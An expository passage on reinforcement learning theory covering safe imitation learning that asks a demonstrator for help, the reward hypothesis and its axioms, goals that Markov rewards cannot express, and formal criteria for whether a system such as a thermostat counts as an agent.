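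The two hypotheses from before can serve as models of a demonstrator whose only actions are a and b. The lowest probability that either model assigns is 0.1 for a and 0.1 for b, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.8. If the demonstrator then chooses a, the weight of the first model rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The same calculation misled the earlier agent, but it is correct here because the demonstrator's choice depends on which model is true. Three such answers in a row reduce the weight of the second model to 1/730. If α is 0.01, the imitator then drops that model, stops asking and acts as the first model predicts.

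The imitator might drop the true model by bad luck. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this ever happening is at most α divided by the true model's prior weight, or 2% in this example. As long as it keeps the true model, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. Counting also the actions the demonstrator takes when asked for help, no action is more than twice as likely at any step as it would be with the demonstrator in charge, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

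Small increases at each step could still multiply over a long interaction. Cohen and colleagues therefore show that requests for help become rare, which means the remaining models come to agree. They conclude that if an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting throughout, it stays unlikely with the imitator. Nobody has to list the dangerous events or attach a penalty to them. Ortega's agent lacks this safeguard because it averages its hypotheses instead of taking the lowest probability. If 1% of the weight is on hypotheses in which pouring water on burning oil is the right action, the agent will pour the water at least 1% of the time.

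This caution could require many requests for help, at least in theory. Ortega's bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w, while Cohen and colleagues' bound grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than the true model's prior weight. For a prior weight of 2^(−100), their limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help exceeds 10^120, whereas Ortega's limit on mistakes was 69. The two limits apply to different quantities, but Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on the prior weight a weakness. They suggest starting with a run of pure demonstrations, which can raise the true model's weight quickly.

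The imitator in their simulation did far better than the bound suggests. Using about half a million models, it learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Roughly 12,000 steps per run required a recommendation, so the requests for help amount to about 4% of those.

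The guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is among the models, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Someone also has to choose α without knowing the true model's prior weight. The result about unlikely events also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way, whoever took it.

### When an agent should learn from its own actions

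The mixture agents of Alexander and colleagues behave as if a lottery at the start had picked one of several agents, and they do update on their own actions. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to an agent that plays a with probability 0.9 and another that plays a with probability 0.1. Its first action is equally likely to be a or b. If it is a, the mixture plays a again with probability 0.82, just like the agent that deluded itself.

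Here the update is right because the aim is to infer which agent won the lottery. The idea of a lottery comes from ancient Athens, which filled public offices by lot. A program could store the winner's name in memory, but a function of the history has no private memory, so the past actions are the only evidence of who won. They are good evidence because the draw influenced them, just as the prize's location influenced the expert. In Ortega's case, the unknown is which rule the world follows, and the agent's random choice of a hypothesis is unrelated to that rule.

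A two-step environment shows what the update achieves. The reward is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Each original agent repeats its first action with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its value is 0.82, and the mixture has the same value. An agent that held a new lottery at every step would match only half the time, for a value of 0.5. If the reward were instead given for different actions, that agent would do better than the others, with 0.5 against 0.18, but it would still not behave like either original agent.

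Alexander and colleagues prove that in every environment where the original agents have well-defined values, the value of the mixture is the weighted average of those values. The same holds for any intelligence score that is a weighted sum of values. Mixing agents therefore can't produce one that is worse than the worst of them or better than the best. It follows that an agent whose score is strictly higher than those of all similar agents must be deterministic, in a certain formal sense, because an agent that acts at random is a mixture of others and can't score higher than all of them.

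The percepts in this framework include rewards, which the theorem about value requires. The construction would work equally well for agents that receive only observations.

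## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

For Ortega's agent, maximising reward is one pattern to learn among many. Many reinforcement learning researchers instead treat every goal as a case of maximising reward. Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed this view in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. According to Sutton, having any goal amounts to trying to maximise, on average, the sum of the rewards an agent receives, where each reward is a single number.

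If Sutton is right, a definition of an agent that includes a reward rules out no goals, because any other goal, such as sorting mail accurately or satisfying Hibbard's averaged human ratings, could be translated into rewards without losing anything. Otherwise, the definition leaves out some purposes an agent could have.

### The case for reward

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their case is restated in slides for a 2025 course at McGill University. Researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. This has worked well within each specialty, but the separate abilities have been hard to combine. Maximising reward is instead a single problem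 that can express many goals, such as minimising hunger for an animal, maximising wins for a Go program or maximising cleanliness for a kitchen robot.

Silver and colleagues also claimed that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. They regarded methods that handle several objectives separately as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), arguing that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

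Showing that every goal can be written as a reward requires knowing what counts as a goal. A list of goals that can be written this way isn't enough, however long it is.

### Five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories. Since agents and environments can behave randomly, the preferences also cover lotteries, which produce different histories with given probabilities. In any environment, one agent serves the goal better than another if it produces the preferred lottery at every history length beyond some point.

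They then ask when a Markov reward can express such a goal. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action. They prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory.

- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare a gain in justice with a gain in mercy, and isn't indifferent either, breaks this axiom.
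- **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A player who prefers whichever strategy would win head to head breaks it in rock-paper-scissors. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such cycles are common among game strategies.
- **Independence:** If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with C in the same proportion. A limit on average risk can break this.
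- **Continuity:** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who considers C infinitely bad breaks it, because even a tiny chance of C would spoil the lottery.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** Putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), from 0 to 1. Someone who never wants the same dinner twice running breaks it, because having fish today reverses tomorrow's preference between fish and pasta.

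The last axiom uses lotteries to compare strengths of preference without assuming numbers. If γ(t) is 1, a coin toss between "t, then history A" and "history B" must be exactly as good as a coin toss between "t, then history B" and "history A". The agent goes through t half the time in either case, and it must not care which history t delays.

When all five axioms hold, there is a utility function u with

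u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for experience t. If t has a reward of 2 and a factor of 0.5, and the rest of the history is worth 6, the whole is worth 5. The factor is a discount that can vary from one experience to the next, and it makes the result a little more generous than Sutton's wording. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom, and that otherwise the agent may need the multiplier as a second signal. Bowling and colleagues suggest that the designer could apply the multipliers before sending the rewards, so that the agent still receives one number.

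### What a limit on risk does

Independence is the hardest of the first four axioms to picture, and economists long distrusted it. Bowling and colleagues show how a limit on an average can break it. Their numbers could describe a taxi firm where a fast trip earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while a slow trip earns 0 and scores +1. The firm wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above.

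The firm prefers tossing a coin between fast and slow trips to always driving fast, because always driving fast breaks the limit. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with slow trips. With the coin toss, the firm now drives fast a quarter of the time and earns 0.25. With the other option, it drives fast half the time, earns 0.5 and just meets the limit. Both options are now allowed, so the firm's preference reverses.

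Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such limits don't always fit their notion of a goal. This conclusion is consistent, but it depends partly on how they define a goal. A regulator who caps a fleet's average accident rate has an intelligible aim, and the reversal occurs because the cap applies to the whole fleet instead of to each trip. The theorem is most useful for showing which axiom someone would have to give up to have such a goal.

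A weaker objection is that human choices violate the axioms, as psychologists have shown many times. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

### Rewards that depend on the history

The first four axioms are enough to guarantee a utility function on histories. From there it is a short step to a reward, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is the change in utility that the step brings:

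reward for t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose the utility of a history is 0 at the start, then 2, 1 and 5 after successive steps. If the reward for each step is the utility after it minus the utility before it, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the final utility of 5. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a score for a whole trajectory into a reward for each step.

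Bowling and colleagues therefore say that, with rewards of this kind, the reward hypothesis holds trivially under the first four axioms. Over an endless interaction there may still be no best policy, as in the game where waiting one more step is always better. Calculating the reward may also require the complete history, which a system with limited memory can't keep.

AIXI's environments can already base each reward on the whole history, so the time axiom restricts the Markov decision processes that most practical work uses, but not universal theories of intelligence. However, some of the rewards may be negative, like the −1 in the example, and Legg and Hutter's original measure doesn't allow negative rewards.

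### Two states and four policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a goal that no Markov reward can express. The environment alternates between two states whatever the agent does, and the agent has two actions, L and R. The goal is to choose different actions in the two states. If we name each policy by its action in state 1 followed by its action in state 2, LR and RL are acceptable, while LL and RR are not.

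Let x be the reward in state 1 and y the reward in state 2, with a subscript for the action. If the agent starts in state 1 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, one round of two steps is worth:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value of a round |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Yes | x_L + γy_R |
| RL | Yes | x_R + γy_L |
| LL | No | x_L + γy_L |
| RR | No | x_R + γy_R |

Later rounds repeat the first one at a discount, so the ranking depends on these values alone. The two acceptable policies, LR and RL, together contain each of the four rewards once. The two unacceptable ones, LL and RR, do too, so both pairs have the same total. If LR and RL are both optimal, each with value M, then LL and RR also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M and all four policies are optimal.

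A reward can favour one acceptable policy only by disadvantaging the other. If L in state 1 and R in state 2 each give a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9, LR is worth 1.9 a round and RL is worth 0, less than either unacceptable policy, LL or RR. Even if the acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value, they can't each be worth more than both LL and RR, because the values of LR and RL add up to the same total as those of LL and RR.

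A reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise, solves the problem. LR and RL then receive 1 at every step after the first, while LL and RR receive nothing. This reward isn't Markov in the original two states because it depends on the previous action, but it becomes Markov if the designer adds that action to the description of the state. The counterexample therefore applies only to Markov rewards for a given description of the states, and not to rewards on histories.

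It also shows the time axiom failing. R is the better continuation after L in state 1, but L is better after R. A fixed factor can weaken or remove a preference, but can't reverse it.

Abel and colleagues give a second example of a goal that no reward can express, even a reward that depends on the agent's history. The only acceptable policy keeps the agent in its starting state. An unacceptable policy also keeps it there, but would act differently in another state that the agent never reaches under either policy. The two policies produce identical histories, so they earn identical rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences of this kind, which concern only what an agent would do in situations it never reaches.

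Abel and colleagues use Markov rewards because they are standard, easy to interpret and easier to learn than rewards that depend on history, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with length. For any finite environment, their algorithm efficiently finds a Markov reward for the goal or reports that none exists. Under nearly every setting they tried in small random environments, some randomly chosen goals had no such reward, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. A goal may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

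### Risk, several objectives and abilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at three kinds of goal that people might want to set. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks every policy correctly. It is much easier to find a reward that only has to identify the best policy, since any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some Markov reward. But training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

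Skalse and Abate's first case is risk aversion. Many people would take a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a curved utility function such as the square root, under which the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve. This is because, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way have totals that differ only by a rescaling and a constant.

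Silver and colleagues were right that a reward can represent risk aversion, at least without discounting, provided that it can depend on the total points so far. The reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. The first 4 points then give a reward of 2, and the next 5 give only 1.

A penalty for variance can be hard to express as a reward. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the penalty is large, it should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the difficulty to the time axiom and propose adding more information to the state, which makes this behaviour optimal. But a variance penalty can also break independence, and then no reward gives the right ranking. Suppose an agent's score is its average minus its variance. A one-in-four chance of 2 points, and otherwise 0, has an average of 0.5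 and a variance of 0.75, for a score of −0.25. The agent would rather have 0 for certain, even though the gamble can't leave it worse off, so perhaps it matters little that rewards can't express this preference.

Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of them. Suppose one policy averages 10 points on safety and 0 on speed, another averages 0 and 10, and a third averages 4 on both. Someone who wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible will choose the third. But for any weights from 0 to 1 that add up to 1, the third policy scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no such weighting favors the third.

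Whether a reward based on the history can express the goal depends on whether the lower number is taken before or after averaging over runs. Vamplew and Foale scored their agent by the lower of its two totals in each run. That score is a utility function on histories, so a reward equal to each increase in the lower total can express it. But if the goal concerns the lower of the two averages, even a reward on histories fails. The two specialists each have a lower average of 0, while tossing a coin at the start to decide which of them to follow gives an average of 5 on both objectives. Under any reward, the coin toss would have an expected value halfway between those of the two specialists, so it could never beat both.

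The third case is goals about what an agent *could* do, which Skalse and Abate call modal. An example is "always be able to return to the start", which requires the agent to keep a way back open but not to use it. For any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and use that list to write an ordinary reward. No single reward works in all environments unless the modal goal doesn't really depend on what is possible.

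Suppose an agent walks through a door and never turns round. Its history is the same whether or not the door has locked behind it, so a fixed function of the history can't give different rewards in the two cases. The agent could use its model of the world to estimate whether the door is locked, as with Mennen's lamp in the locked room, but the estimate may be wrong. AIXI's framework avoids the problem because the environment issues the reward, and a program that runs the door can make the reward depend on whether the door is locked.

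Skalse and Abate give a practical reason for wanting modal goals. A robot that trains in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it learns to avoid both dangerous states and states from which danger is close. They also point out that specialised algorithms already handle some goals of each of the three kinds, so a goal that can't be written as a Markov reward may still be learnable.

### When safety comes first

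A goal that breaks only continuity needs a fairly small change to the reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an agent with one infinitely bad outcome. The agent prefers any lottery with no chance of this outcome to any lottery with even the slightest chance of it. They show that two numbers can represent these preferences. The agent first compares the probabilities of avoiding the outcome, and uses expected reward only to break ties.

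With suitable discounting, much of the standard theory still holds. A single deterministic policy is still best from every starting state, which isn't generally true when the goal includes a limit on an average. But the percept would have to include two numbers, so a definition that gives the agent a single reward would still exclude this goal.

An agent that puts safety strictly first would choose a plan that is 99.91% safe and achieves nothing over one that is 99.90% safe and cures a disease. If nearly every action changes the risk a little, ties in safety hardly ever occur, so the agent's second objective hardly ever affects its choice. Many people who say that safety comes first may not really have this preference, since they accept small risks such as driving to work. A large penalty in an ordinary reward would often be closer to what they mean. With a penalty of 1,000,000 points, a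 one-in-a-million risk lowers the expected reward by 1 point. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice.

### Biological goals

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have goals of the excluded kinds. They first concede that showing an animal has several drives, such as hunger and thirst, isn't enough to refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number. The way it combines them can even vary with the animal's circumstances, if the state includes those circumstances.

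Hamidi and Deacon object to the form of the drives. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds rather than maximize them. They compare this to gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Like the taxi firm's safety limit, such a budget can violate independence and continuity. The best policy may also have to be random, such as foraging with a probability of one half, whereas any goal that a reward can express has at least one best policy that is deterministic.

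The lethal limits alone don't show that independence fails, because an ordinary utility function can give a low value to any history in which the animal overheats and dies. Independence fails only if the limit applies to an average across possible histories. Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep risk below a set limit instead of trading it off against food. They cite findings that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals instead of one common reward, but a brain could use many signals to pursue a goal that one number can describe.

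They also argue that completeness fails for the longer-term goal of surviving and reproducing, because grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and no common scale makes one better than the other. That seems right about evolution, but a particular grasshopper may still prefer one of its own possible outcomes to another.

The argument about justice and mercy is still the better one against completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues note that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale. They ask researchers to be aware of this restriction and open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't claim that reward should be abandoned.

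### Goals without a reward function

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to abandon reward. Their example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, drink often enough to stay alive, and find a key to a door in the mountains. A reward-maximiser would typically learn one value for each combination of place, thirst and possessions, which would be out of date as soon as the task or the world changed.

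They replace the reward with two functions. One gives the probability that an action completes the goal, and the other gives the probability that it violates no constraint. The agent maximises its chance of completing the goal before any violation:

chance of success = g × c + (1 − g) × c × (average chance of success from the next state)

where g is the probability of completing the goal now and c is the probability of avoiding a violation. If g is 0.2, c is 0.9 and the chance of success from the next state is 0.5, the result is 0.18 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.54.

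For each subgoal, the agent also records where and when it is likely to finish, so it can join plans. If it has a 90% chance of getting the key and then an 80% chance of reaching the honey from there, the combined plan has a 72% chance of success. The agent couldn't calculate that chance from two reward totals, such as 7 and 4.

But the equation has the same form as Bowling and colleagues' formula, with 0.18 as a reward and 0.72 as a discount that depends on the state and action. So this part of the goal can be written as a Markov reward. The rule for ties can't, because it requires the agent to take the quickest of the plans with the highest chance of success, which is another strict priority and breaks continuity. Ringstrom and Schrater's strongest argument is that, for planning, probabilities of named events are easier to reuse, combine and check than a total of points.

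In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two reward functions can express the same preferences, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have the same meaning. This comparison separates the question of what a notation can express from the question of how convenient it is to use. Markov rewards are convenient because efficient planning methods exist for them, but limits on averages, strict priorities and logical formulas about time can express goals that Markov rewards can't.

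Changing the notation can also change the goal by accident. Abel and Ho imagine a runner training for a marathon who adds a reward for improving on the previous day's time. Suppose the runner earns a point for each minute of improvement and loses none for getting slower. The runner can then get five minutes faster, slow down by five minutes and repeat, earning five points per cycle without getting faster overall. Deducting a point for each minute lost would bring the total for each cycle to zero.

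Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as preferences of some kind. This claim is weaker than Sutton's, since the preferences needn't satisfy the five axioms, and it gives reward no special place. Doubling every reward in an environment leaves the preferences unchanged, but it changes the history of an agent whose percepts include the reward.

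## Whether a policy alone is enough to count as an agent

By the definition used so far, a thermostat is an agent. It receives a temperature, turns a heater on or off, and follows a rule that gives an action for every history. A thermostat whose switch has jammed in the "on" position is also an agent, because "always on" is a function from histories to actions. Many people would call the working thermostat a doubtful case and say the jammed one is not an agent. They may suspect that the definition counts both as agents because it leaves out reward.

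Including a reward in every percept wouldn't exclude either thermostat, since Legg and Hutter's definition includes one and still counts an algorithm that outputs the digits of √e as an agent. A stricter definition could require the policy to maximise some reward.

### A reward for every deterministic policy

Take any deterministic policy λ and define a reward by

r(h, a) = 1 if a is the action λ takes after history h, and 0 otherwise

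With discounting, λ earns 1 at every step, which is the most that any policy can earn. A policy that would act differently after some history earns less from that point on. So λ is the only policy that is optimal after every history, and this holds in every environment. (The comparison has to start from every history because two policies that differ only after histories that never happen earn the same total from the beginning.)

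For a working thermostat set to 20 degrees, the matching reward function rewards "on" below 20 degrees and "off" otherwise. For a thermostat jammed on, it always rewards "on". In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly note that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having exactly that goal. They add that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

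Policies that act at random are different, because no reward can make them uniquely optimal. Suppose that after some history a policy plays L with probability 0.7 and R with probability 0.3, and that L leads to an expected total reward of 5 and R to 3. The mixture's expected total is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4, so always playing L would be better. The mixture can be optimal only if L and R have the same expected total, and then always playing L does equally well. Replacing each random choice with the best available action therefore gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the original.

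If ties are allowed, random policies also qualify, because a reward that is always 0 makes every policy optimal. Requiring a policy to maximise some reward is therefore not much use, since it excludes nothing if ties are allowed and only random policies if they aren't. Without ties, the jammed thermostat would still count as an agent, but Kim and Lee's AIQI and Hamidi and Deacon's foraging animal would not, because both act partly at random.

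Saying that a system maximises some reward is therefore only another way of writing down its policy. Anyone who writes the matching reward must already know what the policy does after every history, so the reward can't help to predict anything new. A claim about a particular reward can be much more informative. Knowing that a program plays to win at chess helps to predict its moves in positions it has never encountered, because the goal is far simpler than a list of moves and concerns the result of the game rather than the moves themselves. Several proposed criteria of agency build on these differences, and none requires the system to receive a reward.

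### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

The least demanding proposal doesn't mention goals. Abel and colleagues, in their paper on plasticity and empowerment, suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its observations and actions can each influence the other. A jammed thermostat fails this test because nothing it observes affects what it does. A working thermostat passes, but so does the float valve in a toilet cistern. Anyone who doubts that a thermostat is an agent will want a stronger condition.

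The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one. People predict a falling stone by physics, but they predict a chess player by asking what the player wants and believes. Dennett called the second method the intentional stance and held that it is justified when it is useful for prediction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then compares two kinds of description. A "device" description specifies the response to each input directly. An "agent" description names a utility function and supposes that the system usually takes the best action for it, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds,

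probability of agent = P(outputs | agent) / [P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device)]

where both terms are conditional on the inputs, and each averages over all the descriptions of its kind.

The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions assumed it was heading for one of the balloons. The device descriptions chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead, which allows more than 10^14 deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 100 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach.

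Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". "If the room is colder than the setting, heat it" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. The jammed thermostat should be classed as a device, since hardly any description is shorter than "always on". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, is at the other extreme. The network is purely reactive, since it can play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

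Whether a policy counts as an agent depends heavily on the observer's prior. Under a universal prior, a device can be described as a general planning program plus a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the fixed length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computations, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the computation used in planning. To compensate, they propose penalising complicated goals twice as heavily. That may work, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

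MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a number, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's decisions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be optimising.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are the predictions, one for each level of competence.
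3. Score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's actual decisions, and keep the best score.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives 0.8 to the cheese, for a score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at even odds scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it. The absolute value of Alexander and Hutter's intelligence score likewise credits consistent failure.

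Suppose the room is equally likely to start cold or comfortable, and running the heater takes it from cold to comfortable or from comfortable to hot. The working thermostat always leaves the room comfortable, so the goal of comfort predicts all its decisions and it scores 0.69 on this measure. The jammed one makes the room comfortable only half the time and scores 0. But if the goal can be any function of the final temperature, the jammed thermostat also scores 0.69, because "make the room as hot as possible" predicts its behavior perfectly. The measure distinguishes the two thermostats only if someone decides beforehand that comfort is the relevant goal.

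MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the goal is about. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, and the utility function can take any form, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This is the same problem as the matching reward, and they avoid it by considering only goals about other things, such as the state of the environment. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. A system may also get a low score only because nobody tested the right goal.

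The score also depends on which situations a system encounters. Two policies that choose different opening moves but would act identically in every other situation may visit different parts of the environment and receive very different scores.

### Would the behaviour change?

A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water, but only by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that a criterion for agency should consider what a system would do in other circumstances. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

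In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change over repeated trials will head left.

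Further experiments can reveal the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The experimenter doesn't have to assume a utility function at the start, since the procedure is meant to find one.

Suppose someone alters the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by this criterion it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They likewise hold that in reinforcement learning, a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are.

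A better thermostat could meet the criterion on its own. If it detected that the room got colder whenever the heater ran, it could switch to running the heater when the room was too warm. Like AIXI, it would adapt while remaining a fixed function from histories to actions. The criterion therefore picks out certain policies by comparing what they do in different environments, and requires nothing beyond the policy itself.

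The test requires experiments that change the effects of actions, and the system must be able to learn of the change. A person who hasn't heard that the heater now cools will still turn it on in a cold room. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the system's ultimate goal, whatever leads to it will look like the goal. Kenton and colleagues also report that their algorithm classifies a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent.

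### The choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that no criterion can avoid choices of this kind. They divide an account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior decision about what counts as meeting it, and they call the four decisions together a reference frame.

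One could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or around the box and the heater. Its action may seem to come from the thermostat itself or from whoever set the dial, depending on which causes the model includes. Its goal might be a room at 20 degrees or just a switch in a certain position. It adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change. The thermostat is therefore an agent in some frames and not in others.

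Abel and colleagues concede that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their claim, and they leave open how to choose between frames. The last gap is serious, because without a principle for choosing, a rock could count as an agent under a generous enough frame. They suggest that one principle might be how well a frame helps predict or explain a system.

Agency depends on a frame of reference, as speed does, but it isn't a matter of taste, because people who agree on the frame can agree on the answer. The purpose of the question often determines which frame to use. Someone who is about to rewire a heater needs to know whether the thermostat will adapt to the change, so Kenton and colleagues' test is the relevant one. Someone who only wants to predict the thermostat's next action can use whichever description predicts best. A reward signal wouldn't remove the need to choose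 a frame, since wiring one into the jammed thermostat wouldn't change what it does.

### What competence reveals about the world

A policy by itself gives no information about the environment, because any policy can operate in any environment with the same actions and observations. Knowing that the policy is good at something does provide such information. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works.

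The environment gives no reward and has fixed transition probabilities. It has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is deterministic and receives a goal as input, along with its history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

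If p is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, one can calculate an estimate of p from the agent's policy, with

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, so δ is 0.5. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals with 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it can handle long enough goals.

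The proof extracts this information by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a lever works only some of the time. The agent's first move commits it to one of two outcomes, either that the lever works at most k times in 100 pulls or that it works more than k times, and the agent succeeds if that outcome occurs. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If its choice flips when k is around 70, we can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent or asking what it believes.

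The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model of the environment in the sense that its policy determines one, but not that the agent has a separate component that stores the model or consults it when planning. The model can also be inaccurate for rare events. For p = 0.0001, with 101 subgoals and the same failure rate, the error could be as large as 0.002, twenty times the probability itself.

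Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal just by picking the action that is more likely to work, and its choices need not reveal how likely either action is to work. A thermostat is much like this, since it only has to select the switch setting that brings the room closer to 20 degrees.

Real agents are rarely equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the requirement of uniform competence with a separate guarantee for each transition. It uses goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single transition probability. If the agent does well on those goals, its behaviour gives a good estimate of that probability, even if it does badly on other goals.

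*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that a policy that is optimal for only one reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

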